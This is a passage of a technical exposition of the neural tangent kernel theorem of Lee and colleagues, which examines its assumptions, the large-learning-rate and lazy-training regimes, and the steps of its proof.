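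Lee and colleagues write out the proof that the kernel stays nearly constant for both gradient descent and gradient flow. They write out the comparison with the linearised network only for gradient flow, and remark that the argument for gradient descent is similar.

### Width, depth and initial weights

All hidden layers have the same width n, although the proof also allows different widths if the ratio of any two tends to a positive constant. The result fails if one layer keeps a fixed width. The average over that layer's units stays random, so K̂ does too, however wide the other layers are, and the outputs are a mixture of Gaussians even before training. If every width goes to infinity but at different rates, the theorem of Matthews and colleagues still gives Gaussian outputs at initialisation, but the theorem for trained networks does not apply as stated.

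The depth L is fixed while the width n grows. In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, for example, the mean of K̂(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of K̂(x, x) is exactly (1 + 5/n)^L. A ratio of 1 would mean that K̂(x, x) is not random. With 10 layers of 1,000 units the ratio is 1.05, and for fixed L it tends to 1 as n grows. If the depth grows with the width, with L = n, the ratio tends to e⁵, about 148, and the untrained outputs are far from Gaussian.

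The theorem also assumes a fixed training set. Adding an example can only lower λ_min and raise λ_max, so a network wide enough for 100 examples may be too narrow for 10,000. Lee and colleagues varied the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples and found that the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the number of examples and shrank with the width. They suggest that a wider network can compensate for more data, but the theorem does not establish how fast the width would have to grow.

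Finally, the theorem assumes that the initial parameters are independent standard Gaussians. Hanin's result for untrained networks allows other distributions with mean zero, but the proof for trained networks uses bounds on the norms of Gaussian matrices. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning a pretrained network, because pretraining has already made the starting weights depend on each other and on earlier data.

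### When the tangent kernel is positive definite

The theorem assumes that Θ(X, X) has full rank, so that λ_min > 0. For a vector c of N coefficients, cᵀΘ̂_0c is the squared length of the gradient of the combination Σ c_i f(x_i). If this length is zero, changing the parameters of the linearised network does not change that combination, so training never corrects an error in it.

ReLU networks without biases give simple examples of this. Doubling the input doubles the output, whatever the parameters, so training cannot give x and 2x the same nonzero label. A zero input always gives a zero output. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) uses a zero input as its example of a singular kernel matrix, since it contributes a row of zeros. Opposite inputs can also make the matrix singular. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x, because φ(u) − φ(−u)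 = u for the ReLU. With more than d opposite pairs, some nontrivial linear combination of these differences is therefore always zero. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) proves that a tangent kernel is singular on symmetric sets of this kind.

For a case where the condition holds, Lee and colleagues cite Jacot and colleagues, who proved positivity for inputs on the unit sphere. They describe the activation as one that "grows non-polynomially", which cannot be what they mean, because their own smoothness condition limits φ to linear growth. The proposition of Jacot and colleagues requires φ to be Lipschitz and not a polynomial. (Their networks have biases, so opposite pairs are not a counterexample.)

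Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *The Positivity of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, removed the restriction to the sphere. Suppose that φ is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial, and that the network has at least one hidden layer. If the network has biases, Θ(X, X) is positive definite for every set of distinct inputs. If it has none, Θ(X, X) is still positive definite as long as no two inputs are proportional. The two cases are related because a bias acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, and (x, 1) and (x′, 1) are proportional only if x = x′.

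The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. There cᵀΘc is a sum of expected squares, one for each kind of parameter. If it is zero then every square is zero, including the one that belongs to the output weights, which means that

Σ c_i φ(w x_i + b) = 0 for all w and b

Carvalho and colleagues show that for distinct inputs and nonzero c, only polynomials satisfy this identity.

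The conditions are close to the weakest possible. A repeated input gives the matrix two equal rows, which makes it singular. If φ is a polynomial, a network of fixed depth can only compute polynomials of bounded degree, so a large enough training set can have labels that the network cannot fit. Earlier results required inputs on a sphere, an analytic activation, or ReLU units with well-separated data.

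Given this result, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) call positivity a mild assumption in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*. The assumption is mild if λ_min only has to be positive, but a positive λ_min can still be tiny. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer, σ_w² = 2, no biases and first-layer variance 1, λ_min is 1.06 for two inputs at an angle of 60° and 0.006 for two inputs at 1°. Training therefore removes the difference between the two inputs' errors about 180 times more slowly at 1°. A smaller λ_min also loosens the theorem's bounds and raises the threshold width.

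Lee and colleagues separately require that the training inputs be distinct and lie in a bounded set. This excludes ordinary datasets where identical inputs have different labels, as in repeated noisy measurements. The network must give identical inputs the same output, so its training error cannot go to zero on such data.

### A smooth activation function

The activation φ must have a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, so that its slope never changes abruptly. The functions tanh and erf qualify, as does the softplus, ln(1 + e^u), a smooth approximation of the ReLU. The ReLU itself fails the Lipschitz condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

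Many of the paper's experiments, including the measurements of how much the kernel changes at different widths, use ReLU networks, which do not meet this condition. Their agreement with the theory is evidence that the result holds beyond the cases its proof covers, but it does not test the theorem itself. The test of the Gaussian formulas with 100 trained networks used tanh, which does meet the condition.

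The smoothness condition is probably a limitation of the proof more than of the result. Mosig García and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tangent kernel of a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer stays well conditioned during training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025), which also studies ReLU networks, cites later proofs that, with squared error, the kernel converges to Θ uniformly over inputs and training times.

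### The critical learning rate

The theorem requires training with squared error, gradients computed on the whole training set, and a learning rate η below η_critical. Gradient flow has no limit on η.

Each finite step multiplies the linearised network's error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks in every direction if η < 2/λ_max. The theorem requires the stricter condition η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max). The largest of the factors |1 − ηλ| is then 1 − ηλ_min, which the proof uses. With a single training point, λ_min and λ_max are equal, so the theorem's threshold is half the stability limit. In the earlier example with Θ = 2, the threshold is 0.5 and the limit is 1. At learning rates between the two, the linearised network still converges, but the theorem does not apply as stated.

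For larger training sets, the two thresholds are nearly equal. In the same ReLU network, 100 mutually perpendicular inputs give a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.32 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues range from 1.68 to 33.5, so η_critical is 0.057 and the stability limit is 0.060. The threshold falls roughly as 1/N here because the loss is a sum over examples. Averaging the loss over examples instead would remove this dependence.

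### What happens at larger learning rates

In the linearised network, a rate above 2/λ_max makes the error grow without limit. A real network of finite width often recovers. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain why with a model that one can follow by hand. It is a network with one hidden layer of n units and the identity as its activation, trained on a single example with input 1 and label 0. If u and v are the vectors of first-layer and second-layer weights, the output is f = u·v/√n and the tangent kernel is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Gradient descent then gives, with nothing neglected,

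f_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ_t + η²f_t²/n) f_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + (ηf_t²/n)(ηλ_t − 4)

In a wide network λ_0 is close to 2, so the stability limit 2/λ_0 is close to 1. With η = 1.5, which is above that limit, each step multiplies f by about −2 while f is much smaller than √n, because the terms with f²/n are negligible and λ barely changes. If f starts at size 1, it reaches √n after about five steps when n is 1,000 and about ten when n is a million. By then f²/n is no longer small. Since ηλ − 4 is negative, λ starts to fall, and once it has settled below 2/η = 1.33, the output shrinks and training converges.

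Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. By its end, the kernel has shrunk by an amount that does not vanish as n grows. At learning rates above 4/λ_0, the kernel grows instead and training diverges.

The number of steps before the kernel moves grows like log n, so after any fixed number of steps, the output in this model still tends to a Gaussian as n grows, with a standard deviation that doubles at every step. But the theorem's bound, which covers all times at once, fails. Once the kernel does move, the size of its change depends on the random initial output. The trained output is then no longer a fixed affine function of Gaussian variables, so it need not be Gaussian.

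Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same phases in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on squared error. For ReLU networks, training remained possible at learning rates up to about 12/λ_0, and the best test accuracy often came from rates between 2/λ_0 and this maximum, which the theorem excludes. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the change at 2/λ_0 becomes sharper as the width increases, much like a phase transition.

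Proofs are rarer. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) extends the analysis to a wider class of models but describes one of its central arguments as not completely rigorous, because it does not control how the kernel's eigenvectors change. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) gives a rigorous analysis for a one-hidden-layer network with one-dimensional inputs and all labels zero, trained on one randomly chosen example at a time.

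A step on the input s multiplies the output by roughly 1 − ηλs². One large input can therefore overshoot even when a step on the whole training set would be stable, so the catapult phase begins at a lower curvature than in full-batch training. Within that phase, the outcome depends on the average of log|1 − ηλ_0 s_i²| over the examples. If the average is positive, the loss grows to nearly the order of n/η with high probability. If it is negative, the probability of a spike that size falls only as a power of n/η. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples, this probability is still about 0.25 when n is 10¹². They also prove that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, the kernel cannot fall by a fixed amount without such a spike.

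A learning rate η that is safe at the start of training may later become too large, because the sharpness of the loss can rise. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Under squared error, it is nearly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, according to *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025). Sharpness is constant in the theorem's limit, but in ordinary networks it often rises during training to about 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

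In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026), a different group from Lee et al., trained three small networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. At intermediate rates, the sharpness rose above its initial value along nearly the same curve for every optimiser. Well before the edge of stability, the steps still followed gradient flow closely. Smaller steps are therefore not enough to keep an ordinary network's kernel constant.

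### Why squared error matters

Under squared error the network stops changing once it has fitted the labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such stopping point. For an example of the positive class the loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)), which decreases for ever as f increases. With one training example and a constant kernel Θ, gradient flow gives

df_t/dt = ηΘ/(1 + e^(f_t)), so that f_t + e^(f_t) = f_0 + e^(f_0) + ηΘt

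At late times f_t is close to ln(ηΘt), so it grows slowly but without bound. f_t is also a nonlinear function of f_0, so a Gaussian initial output does not give a Gaussian trained output. The conclusion of Theorem 2.2 therefore fails under cross-entropy at every positive time, even for a network identical to its linearisation.

The weaker claim, that the kernel stays near Θ, also fails if it must hold at all times. Yu and colleagues prove that for every finite width, the kernel differs from Θ by at least λ_min/(2N²) at some pair of inputs and some time. This lower bound does not shrink as the network gets wider. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel did stay near Θ, it would remain positive definite, and training would drive the outputs at the training points to infinity. Some parameters would then grow without limit, and so would the kernel.

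In one of their experiments, a ReLU network of width 2,000 learned alternating labels at six points on a circle, and both its outputs and its kernel kept growing over 10,000 passes through the data. No one has yet proved whether the kernel tends to infinity.

The linearisation may still be a good approximation for a limited time. Lee and colleagues observed that wider networks trained on cross-entropy departed from their linearisations later.

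### What the paper proves and what it only derives or tests

The paper's proof covers fewer cases than its introduction and experiments do. The introduction states that wide networks train like linear models for any loss function, and the experiments cover several architectures and optimisers.

| Setting | What Lee and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network, squared error, gradient flow | A full proof |
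| The same with finite steps and η < η_critical | A proof that the error vanishes and the kernel stays nearly constant; the comparison with the linearised network is said to be similar |
| Momentum | Equations for the linearised network, and experiments |
| Cross-entropy | Equations for the linearised network, which need a numerical solver, and experiments |
| Minibatches | Experiments |
| Convolutional and residual networks | A conditional remark, and experiments |

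For momentum and cross-entropy, the equations describe how the linearised network would train, but the paper does not prove that the real network stays close to it. According to the remark on other architectures, one would have to check that the tangent kernel converges to a positive definite limit and that the gradients do not change too quickly with the parameters.

Much of the Gaussian result also holds for minibatch training. With a constant kernel and squared error, each minibatch step is an affine map of the outputs, so the linearised network has a Gaussian limit for any fixed order of the batches. If the order is random, the outputs partway through training follow a mixture of Gaussians. Once the linearised network has fitted every label, the distribution is a single Gaussian again, because the order of the batches doesn't affect the final function.

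### Output scale and lazy training

The theorem also depends on a choice that is easy to overlook, the factor 1/√n in front of the sum that forms the output. Replace it by a general factor s in the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, so that f = s u·v and λ = s²(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), and train by gradient flow towards a label y. The training equations then imply that λ² − 4s²f² never changes. If ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² starts at its typical value of 2n and f starts at zero, fitting the label y = 1 multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 1/(ns)²). The kernel therefore grows by the following amounts:

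| Output factor s | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10/√n | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 1/n | 41% | 41% |

With the factor 1/√n, a wide network can fit its label while its kernel hardly moves. At a width of 100, multiplying the output by 10 has the same effect as making the network 100 times wider. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach show that almost any model behaves like its linearisation during training if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and starts close to zero. They call this lazy training. Large initial weights can have the same effect. The kernel therefore stays constant because of scale, and making a network very wide is one way to produce that scale.

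With the factor 1/n, known as the mean-field scaling, the kernel changes by the same proportion at every width. If n units each move their parameters by ε in a helpful direction, the output changes by about nsε, where s is the scaling factor. To change the output by 1, each unit therefore needs to move by only 1/√n if s = 1/√n, but by an amount of order 1 if s = 1/n. These larger movements turn the hidden units into different functions of the input, which is called feature learning. When s = 1/n, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n because the gradients are smaller.

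The initial output also differs. A sum of n random terms is of order √n, so dividing it by n gives an output of order 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit. Training then starts from the zero function instead of a random one, and the limit is not the Gaussian process of the theorem. Lee and colleagues note that the mean-field studies available to them instead use a partial differential equation to follow the distribution of the parameters, and cover only networks with one hidden layer.

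Yang and Hu extended the idea to deep networks in 2021 with the maximal-update scaling, which multiplies the output weights by a further 1/√n and adjusts the learning rates so that the features in every layer change as much as possible without diverging. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings for which training is stable and nontrivial, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. In the theorem of Lee and colleagues, the network follows a fixed kernel.

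Networks of finite size can fall between the two. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) studies deep linear networks with a parameter, called richness, that controls how strongly they learn features. The higher the richness, the more the spectrum of the weights shifts and broadens after a single training step.

### The objection from feature learning

Neural networks are useful largely because they learn features, so a theory in which the features stay fixed might seem to leave out the most important part. Chizat and colleagues made a similar objection, that lazy training may be too simple to describe realistic networks. Some evidence supports them: Lewkowycz and colleagues report that studies comparing convolutional networks with their limiting kernels consistently find large gaps in performance, and *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* links large learning rates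 in a two-layer linear network to a kernel that becomes better aligned with the target, which a constant kernel cannot do.

In experiments, Lee and colleagues found close agreement between trained networks and their linearisations, even for a wide residual network, and suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the regime of the theorem. But the experiments used wide layers and small learning rates, so they show that a realistic architecture can be trained in this regime, not that people usually train one this way. They acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from linear. They also report that whether finite or infinitely wide networks perform better depends on the architecture, and that infinitely wide networks do at least as well in many fully connected cases.

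A better reply is that the objection challenges the theorem's relevance but not its truth. The theorem covers only one scaling, with learning rates below a threshold. Zhao (2026) makes much the same distinction in *From Approximation to Emergence*, saying that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. Accepting this reply means accepting that large width alone is not a reason to expect the Gaussian process of Lee and colleagues. One also has to know how the network scales its output and how large its training steps are.

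## How the proof works

The training error falls at a steady rate only if the tangent kernel stays close to Θ, and the kernel stays close only if the error falls fast enough to keep the parameters near their initial values. Lee and colleagues avoid this circularity by first bounding the gradients at every point within a fixed distance of the initial parameters, without reference to training. They then show by induction that training never leaves this region. The network therefore stays close to its linearisation and has the same Gaussian limit.

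Lee et al. write most of the proof in the standard parameterisation. The inequalities below use the NTK parameterisation, where the argument is the same but has fewer powers of n to track.

### The gradients near initialisation

Let J(θ) be the matrix whose N rows are the gradients ∇f(x_i) at the training inputs, so that the tangent kernel matrix is J(θ)J(θ)ᵀ. Write ‖J‖ for the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lemma 1 states that there is a constant κ such that, for every radius C, the following bounds hold with probability approaching 1 as n grows, for all θ and θ̃ within distance C of θ_0 at once:

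‖J(θ)‖ ≤ κ

‖J(θ) − J(θ̃)‖ ≤ (κ/√n) ‖θ − θ̃‖

So the gradients are Lipschitz in the parameters, with a constant that shrinks as the network gets wider.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, use a simple model to show where the factor 1/√n comes from. Take f = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j φ(w_j x), where the input x is a number, each v_j is 1 or −1, and only the w_j are trained. The squared length of the gradient is (x²/n) Σ_j φ′(w_j x)², an average over units that does not shrink with n. Each w_j affects only its own term, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries v_j φ″(w_j x) x²/√n. The largest entry in absolute value, which is of order 1/√n, limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move.

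If the v_j are Gaussian instead, the largest grows like √(2 ln n) and is about 5 when n is a million. Once n is large enough, moving only that unit's first-layer weight changes the gradient by more than a fixed κ allows. The Lipschitz bound therefore needs an extra factor of order √(ln n), which Lee and colleagues omit. Liu and colleagues state their general result up to logarithmic factors. Omitting the factor does not affect the limit, since √(ln n/n) still tends to zero, and the bounds below omit it too.

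Lee and colleagues make a more serious slip in the NTK version of the lemma, which they print without the factor 1/√n. The parameters move by order 1 in this parameterisation, so without the factor the lemma would allow the kernel to change by order 1 too. Their version for the standard parameterisation, which they do prove, has the right scaling.

For deeper networks, the proof also needs a bound on how much each layer can amplify a change in the layers below. Lee and colleagues use one from random matrix theory. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−s²/2), an m × n matrix of independent standard Gaussians stretches no vector by a factor of more than √m + √n + s. For a hidden layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and s = 5, this bound is about 68 and fails with probability below one in 100,000. Multiplying the weights by 1/√n reduces it to about 2.2. A looser bound, the square root of the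 sum of the squared weights, would be about 32 after the same scaling and would grow with the width.

Moving the parameters by at most C adds at most C to the stretching factor. Once √n exceeds C + s, each square weight matrix stretches vectors by at most 3√n, and multiplying by σ_w/√n reduces this to at most 3σ_w. This step relies on the initial weights being Gaussian and on the layer widths staying in proportion. A layer with n inputs and far more outputs, m, could stretch vectors by a factor of roughly √(m/n), which would not stay bounded as m/n grew.

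By induction up through the layers, this bounds the size of the hidden activations if φ grows no faster than linearly. By induction down from the output, it bounds the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units if φ′ is bounded. Comparing those derivatives at two parameter settings requires comparing φ′ at two nearby points, so the proof also needs φ′ to be Lipschitz. Lee and colleagues call these inductions "not difficult" and omit them.

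Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, write out the inequalities for residual networks. Each layer of such a network adds a correction, scaled by a constant α, to the previous layer's output. When the other constants are 1, their bound on the activations contains the factor (1 + 9α)^L. With α = 0.1, this factor is about 25 for five layers and about 15,000 for fifteen, which shows why the proof keeps the depth fixed. Their inequalities give only the version of the lemma without 1/√n, so showing that the kernel is stable still requires an argument like that of Liu and colleagues.

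The lemma also requires the output to be a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Suppose the network instead computes g = tanh(f), where f is that weighted sum. The gradient of g is the gradient of f multiplied by 1 − g², so the kernel at a training point is multiplied by (1 − g²)². Training g from 0 to 0.5 would reduce the kernel there by 44% at any width, even if the kernel of f stayed constant. Liu and colleagues prove that nonlinear outputs in general make the kernel change during training, although each parameter may move very little.

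### Why training stays in the region

Let r_i = f_i(X) − Y be the vector of training errors after i steps. The initial outputs converge in distribution as n increases, so there is a constant R such that ‖r_0‖ ≤ R with probability close to 1 at every large width. Let the radius be C = 3κR/λ_min, and let q = 1 − ηλ_min/3. The claim is that ‖r_i‖ ≤ Rq^i at every step.

Suppose that this holds up to step i. Each step moves the parameters by −ηJ(θ_j)ᵀr_j, a distance of at most ηκRq^j. The total distance so far is then at most

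ηκR(1 + q + q² + …) = ηκR/(1 − q) = 3κR/λ_min = C

so θ_{i+1} is still in the region where the lemma holds. The next error is

r_{i+1} = (I − ηJ̄J(θ_i)ᵀ) r_i

where J̄ is the average of J along the straight line from θ_i to θ_{i+1}. (Lee and colleagues use the value of J at a single point on the line. That is generally possible only for a single output, but the average obeys the same bounds.)

If J̄J(θ_i)ᵀ were equal to Θ, this would be the linear training equation of the infinite-width limit. To allow for the difference, split the matrix into three parts, with ‖·‖ now standing for the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector:

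‖I − ηJ̄J(θ_i)ᵀ‖ ≤ ‖I − ηΘ‖ + η‖Θ − Θ̂_0‖ + η‖Θ̂_0 − J̄J(θ_i)ᵀ‖

- The term ‖I − ηΘ‖ is at most 1 − ηλ_min, because η is below η_critical.
- The term η‖Θ − Θ̂_0‖ is at most ηλ_min/3 with high probability once n is large, because Θ̂_0 converges in probability to Θ.
- The last term is at most 2ηκ²C/√n by the lemma. This is at most ηλ_min/3 once √n ≥ 18κ³R/λ_min².

The sum is at most 1 − ηλ_min/3 = q, so ‖r_{i+1}‖ ≤ Rq^{i+1} and the induction continues. The proof subtracts one third of the limiting network's decay rate, ηλ_min, to allow for the randomness of the initial kernel and another third to allow for the kernel's movement during training. The remaining third drives the error to zero, which requires λ_min to be positive.

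The argument is not circular, because the radius C is fixed before training from κ, R and λ_min, and the lemma covers every point within that radius for the same initial draw. Each step then uses only the error bounds from earlier steps. The lemma's quantifiers are ordered so that one κ works for all radii and only the required width depends on C. If κ had to grow with C, there might be no radius satisfying C = 3κR/λ_min.

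The proof requires only three things of the initial draw: the initial error is moderate, the lemma's bounds hold, and the initial kernel is close to Θ. If the network is wide enough, all three hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

For gradient flow, Lee and colleagues replace the induction with an argument about the time t_1 at which the parameters first reach distance C. Until then, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least λ_min/3, so the error is at most Re^(−ηλ_min t/3). Integrating the speed of the parameters up to t_1 gives a distance of at most C(1 − e^(−ηλ_min t_1/3)). This is less than C, which contradicts the definition of t_1, so the parameters never reach distance C.

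### How far the parameters move

In the induction, the parameters can move a total distance of order 1. Descriptions of wide networks often state that the parameters barely move, which is also true, because that distance is spread over so many parameters that a typical one changes very little.

In the NTK parameterisation, the total distance the parameters move cannot tend to zero as the width grows if the network has to correct an error of fixed size. Liu and colleagues point out that this distance is at least the size of the error divided by the largest gradient norm along the way. In the earlier example with Θ = 2 at the training point, correcting an error of 1 requires a distance of about 1/√2 = 0.71 at every large width. But this distance is spread over many parameters. With one hidden layer, a typical weight moves by about 1/√n, and the n² weights between two hidden layers need to move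 by only about 1/n each.

The standard parameterisation trains the whole weight σ_w ω/√n, so the same change in the network's weights looks smaller by a factor of order √n. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* sets out the two versions of the theorem, which compare as follows:

| | NTK parameterisation | Standard parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | η | η_0/n |
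| Kernel | JJᵀ | JJᵀ/n |
| Distance the parameters move | order 1 | order 1/√n |
| Change in the kernel | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |
| Gap from the linearised network | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |

For the NTK parameterization, the main text of Lee et al. divides the parameters' distance from initialization by √n, which makes it look as though the parameters move by only 1/√n in that case too.

Dividing the standard kernel by n removes the contribution of the biases in the limit, because their contribution to the undivided kernel stays constant while that of the weights grows with the width (Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues, 2020, *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*). The contribution of the first-layer weights also vanishes, because the input dimension d does not grow. So if every layer has the same learning rate, the two parameterisations have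 different limiting kernels, and the trained Gaussian processes differ too. With one hidden layer and no biases, only the output weights contribute to the standard kernel in the limit, and it tends to K/σ_w². Full training then produces samples from the Bayesian posterior under K, as in the earlier case where only the last layer was trained. The layer-dependent learning rates that Lee and colleagues give remove the difference between the parameterisations.

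Liu and colleagues also object to explaining the constant kernel by small parameter movements. What matters is the distance moved multiplied by the curvature of the network, and the distance is not small. They contrast this with the lazy training of Chizat and colleagues, whose criterion requires the following ratio to be small at the start:

(size of the error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (squared length of the gradient)

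Liu and colleagues argue that multiplying the output by a large constant reduces the error relative to the scale of the model, while extra width reduces the second derivatives without changing the error.

### From a stable kernel to a stable network

Since the parameters stay within distance C, the lemma bounds the change in the kernel at any time t:

‖Θ̂_t − Θ̂_0‖ ≤ (‖J(θ_t)‖ + ‖J(θ_0)‖) ‖J(θ_t) − J(θ_0)‖ ≤ 2κ²C/√n = 6κ³R/(λ_min√n)

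We call this last quantity ε. A small change in the kernel does not immediately imply a small change in the outputs, because its effect could build up over a long training run.

Let e_t be the gap f_t(X) − f_t^lin(X) on the training inputs, and let r_t^lin be the errors of the linearised network, so that r_t = r_t^lin + e_t. Subtracting the two training equations under gradient flow gives

de_t/dt = −ηΘ̂_0 e_t − η(Θ̂_t − Θ̂_0)(r_t^lin + e_t)

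The term −ηΘ̂_0 e_t shrinks the gap, and the other term can increase it. Because the other term also contains e_t, integrating the equation bounds the gap in terms of its own past values.

Grönwall's inequality deals with bounds of this kind. If α is non-decreasing, β is never negative, and

u(t) ≤ α(t) + ∫_0^t β(s)u(s) ds

then u(t) ≤ α(t) exp(∫_0^t β(s) ds). One can think of u as a debt, α(t) as the total borrowed by time t, and β as the interest rate. The debt at time t is at most what it would be if the whole amount had been borrowed at the start and had gathered interest ever since.

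Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̂_0, which is at least 2λ_min/3 for a good draw. The linearised error is then at most Re^(−ηλ_0 t). If u(t) = e^(ηλ_0 t)‖e_t‖, solving the equation for e_t and taking norms gives

u(t) ≤ ηεRt + ηε ∫_0^t u(s) ds

By Grönwall's inequality, u(t) ≤ ηεRt e^(ηεt), so

‖e_t‖ ≤ ηεRt e^(−η(λ_0 − ε)t)

When ε < λ_0, the right-hand side rises at first and then decays. Its maximum, εR/(e(λ_0 − ε)) with e ≈ 2.718, bounds the gap at all times. Since ε is proportional to R/√n, the bound is of order R²/√n, as the theorem states.

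This argument works for long training runs only because the error decays exponentially. With λ_0 = 2, R = 1, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound never exceeds 0.02. If the linearised error only stayed below 1 and nothing pulled the two networks together, Grönwall's inequality would give a bound of εte^(εt), which is 742 at time 50. The decay helps in two ways. A changed kernel multiplies the error, so its effect decays as the error does. Both networks also approach the same labels, which removes any gap that has already opened between them.

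For finite steps, the inequalities above are enough to complete the comparison on the training inputs. The gap after step i + 1 is

e_{i+1} = (I − ηΘ̂_0)e_i + η(Θ̂_0 − J̄J(θ_i)ᵀ)r_i

The matrix I − ηΘ̂_0 stretches vectors by a factor of at most q, and the second term is at most ηεRq^i, so by induction ‖e_i‖ ≤ ηεR i q^(i−1). Since i q^(i−1) is at most 1 + q + … + q^(i−1), which is less than 1/(1 − q), the gap is at most 3εR/λ_min. This version does not need Grönwall's inequality, because the earlier induction already bounded the real network's error r_i.

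### The gap at a test point

At a test input x no label pulls the two networks together, so any gap that opens there can remain. Its rate of change is

−η(Θ̂_t(x, X) − Θ̂_0(x, X)) r_t^lin − ηΘ̂_t(x, X) e_t

Applying the lemma to the training inputs together with x shows that the row Θ̂_t(x, X) also changes by at most order 1/√n. For simplicity, we use the same ε to bound this change. The lemma's constants depend on the length of x, so the theorem requires that length to be at most 1, but any other fixed limit would work.

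Let M be the largest length of Θ̂_t(x, X) during training. Integrating over all time gives

|f_t(x) − f_t^lin(x)| ≤ εR/λ_0 + MεR/(λ_0 − ε)²

The first part comes from the changed kernel acting on the linearised errors, and the second from the gap on the training inputs. The training gap must decay as well as stay below a constant multiple of 1/√n, because otherwise its integral could grow in proportion to the training time. With the numbers above and M = 1.1, the bound at the test point is 0.08, about four times the bound on the training inputs.

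For finite steps, sums replace the integrals. The sum of i q^(i−1) over all i is 1/(1 − q)², which is finite, so the gap again remains of order 1/√n at all times.

### From the linearised network to the Gaussian limit

The comparison so far concerns individual networks. For each good initial draw, the trained network and its linearisation are close. To find the distribution of the outputs, write the trained output as

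f_t(x) = Â_t(x)Y + f_0(x) − Â_t(x)f_0(X) + gap

The gap tends to zero in probability. As before, f_0(x) and f_0(X) converge jointly in distribution to a Gaussian vector, and Â_t(x) converges in probability to the fixed row A_t(x). The second limit relies on Θ being invertible and on Θ̂_0 converging to Θ, a result Lee and colleagues take from Greg Yang's 2019 work.

By Slutsky's theorem, if Z_n converges in distribution to Z, and B_n converges in probability to a constant b, then B_nZ_n converges in distribution to bZ, and Z_n + B_n to Z + b. The theorem does not require B_n and Z_n to be independent, which is essential here because the initial kernel and the initial outputs are computed from the same random parameters. However, b must be constant. If the initial kernel had a random limit, the proof would also have to account for how that limit depended on the initial outputs, and the result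 would generally not be Gaussian.

Replacing Â_t(x) with A_t(x) adds the term (Â_t(x) − A_t(x))(Y − f_0(X)). The first factor tends to zero and the second stays bounded with high probability, so the product tends to zero. The remaining expression is a fixed affine function of the initial outputs, and its limit is Gaussian with mean μ_t(x) and variance V_t(x, x), which proves Theorem 2.2.

This last step gives no rate of convergence. Of the three limits it combines, only the gap comes with an explicit power of n. The proof uses only the fact that the other two converge, so Slutsky's theorem gives convergence without a rate. For example, the argument would still hold if the initial outputs were at distance 1/ln(ln n) from their Gaussian limit. That distance tends to zero, but at a width of one million it is 0.38. A rate for the trained network would require rates for the initial outputs and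 the initial kernel, as well as some control over the rare draws that the high-probability bounds exclude.

### Several inputs and several times

Theorem 2.2 concerns one test input at a time, which is not enough to establish a Gaussian process, because two quantities can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian and S is an independent random sign, then Z and SZ are both standard Gaussians, but their sum is not Gaussian because it is zero with probability 1/2.

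The proof extends to m test inputs without new ideas. Stack the inputs into a list X′. The linearised outputs at these inputs form the vector

Â_t(X′)Y + f_0(X′) − Â_t(X′)f_0(X)

where Â_t(X′) is now a matrix with m rows. The theorem of Matthews and colleagues applies to the initial outputs at all m + N inputs jointly, not just one by one. The matrix converges in probability to A_t(X′), and the vector form of Slutsky's theorem gives a joint Gaussian limit. It remains to show that the real network has the same limit. Splitting the failure probability δ among the m inputs, as before, makes all m gaps small together, so the vector of gaps also tends to zero. The trained outputs at X′ are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit, with covariances V_t(x, x′). The argument relies on m being fixed as n grows, so it does not reach the whole function.

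The same reasoning covers several training times, because the bound on the gap holds at all times for the same initial draw. Outputs at different times are affine functions of the same initial outputs, so they are jointly Gaussian too. The covariance between the output at x at time s and the output at x′ at time t is

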